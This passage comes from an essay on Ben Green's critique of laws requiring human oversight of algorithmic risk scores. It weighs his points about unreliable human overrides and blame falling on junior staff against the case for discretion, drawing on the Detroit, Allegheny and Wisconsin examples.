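Green argues that laws like this one wrongly assume that a person who is free to overrule an algorithm will catch its errors. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely. In an October 2026 interview with Hendrix (*A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*), he added that a tool can look accurate on paper and still fail because its users don't want the information it gives them. An official who fears missing a case of harm may not want a low score.

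Green's second objection is that oversight duties allow leaders to buy a flawed tool and then hold junior staff responsible for its mistakes. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. If a legal duty to oversee a risk score has the same effect, a probation officer who accepts a low score will face more blame for a miss. By the earlier calculations, that would lower her threshold and lead her to raise more ratings.

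One reply is that without discretion, nobody would correct the tool's misses. In the thousand-person example, the tool missed 16 people who would go on to do serious harm. If one of them threatened his former partner yesterday, an officer who has heard the threat can take it into account, even though the form covers only his past convictions. Allegheny's call screeners were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. In the Wisconsin bail trial, following the tool automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than leaving them to judges.

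This reply is stronger against a ban on overrides than against Green, who cites the Allegheny study himself and does not want algorithms to decide alone. He argues that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That would deal with a form that gives addiction too little weight, as many federal officers seem to have believed theirs did, but no tool can include every fact that might matter, such as a threat made yesterday. An agency could allow overrides for such facts and require staff to record the source of each, so that a reviewer could check whether the threat was real, recent and missing from the form.
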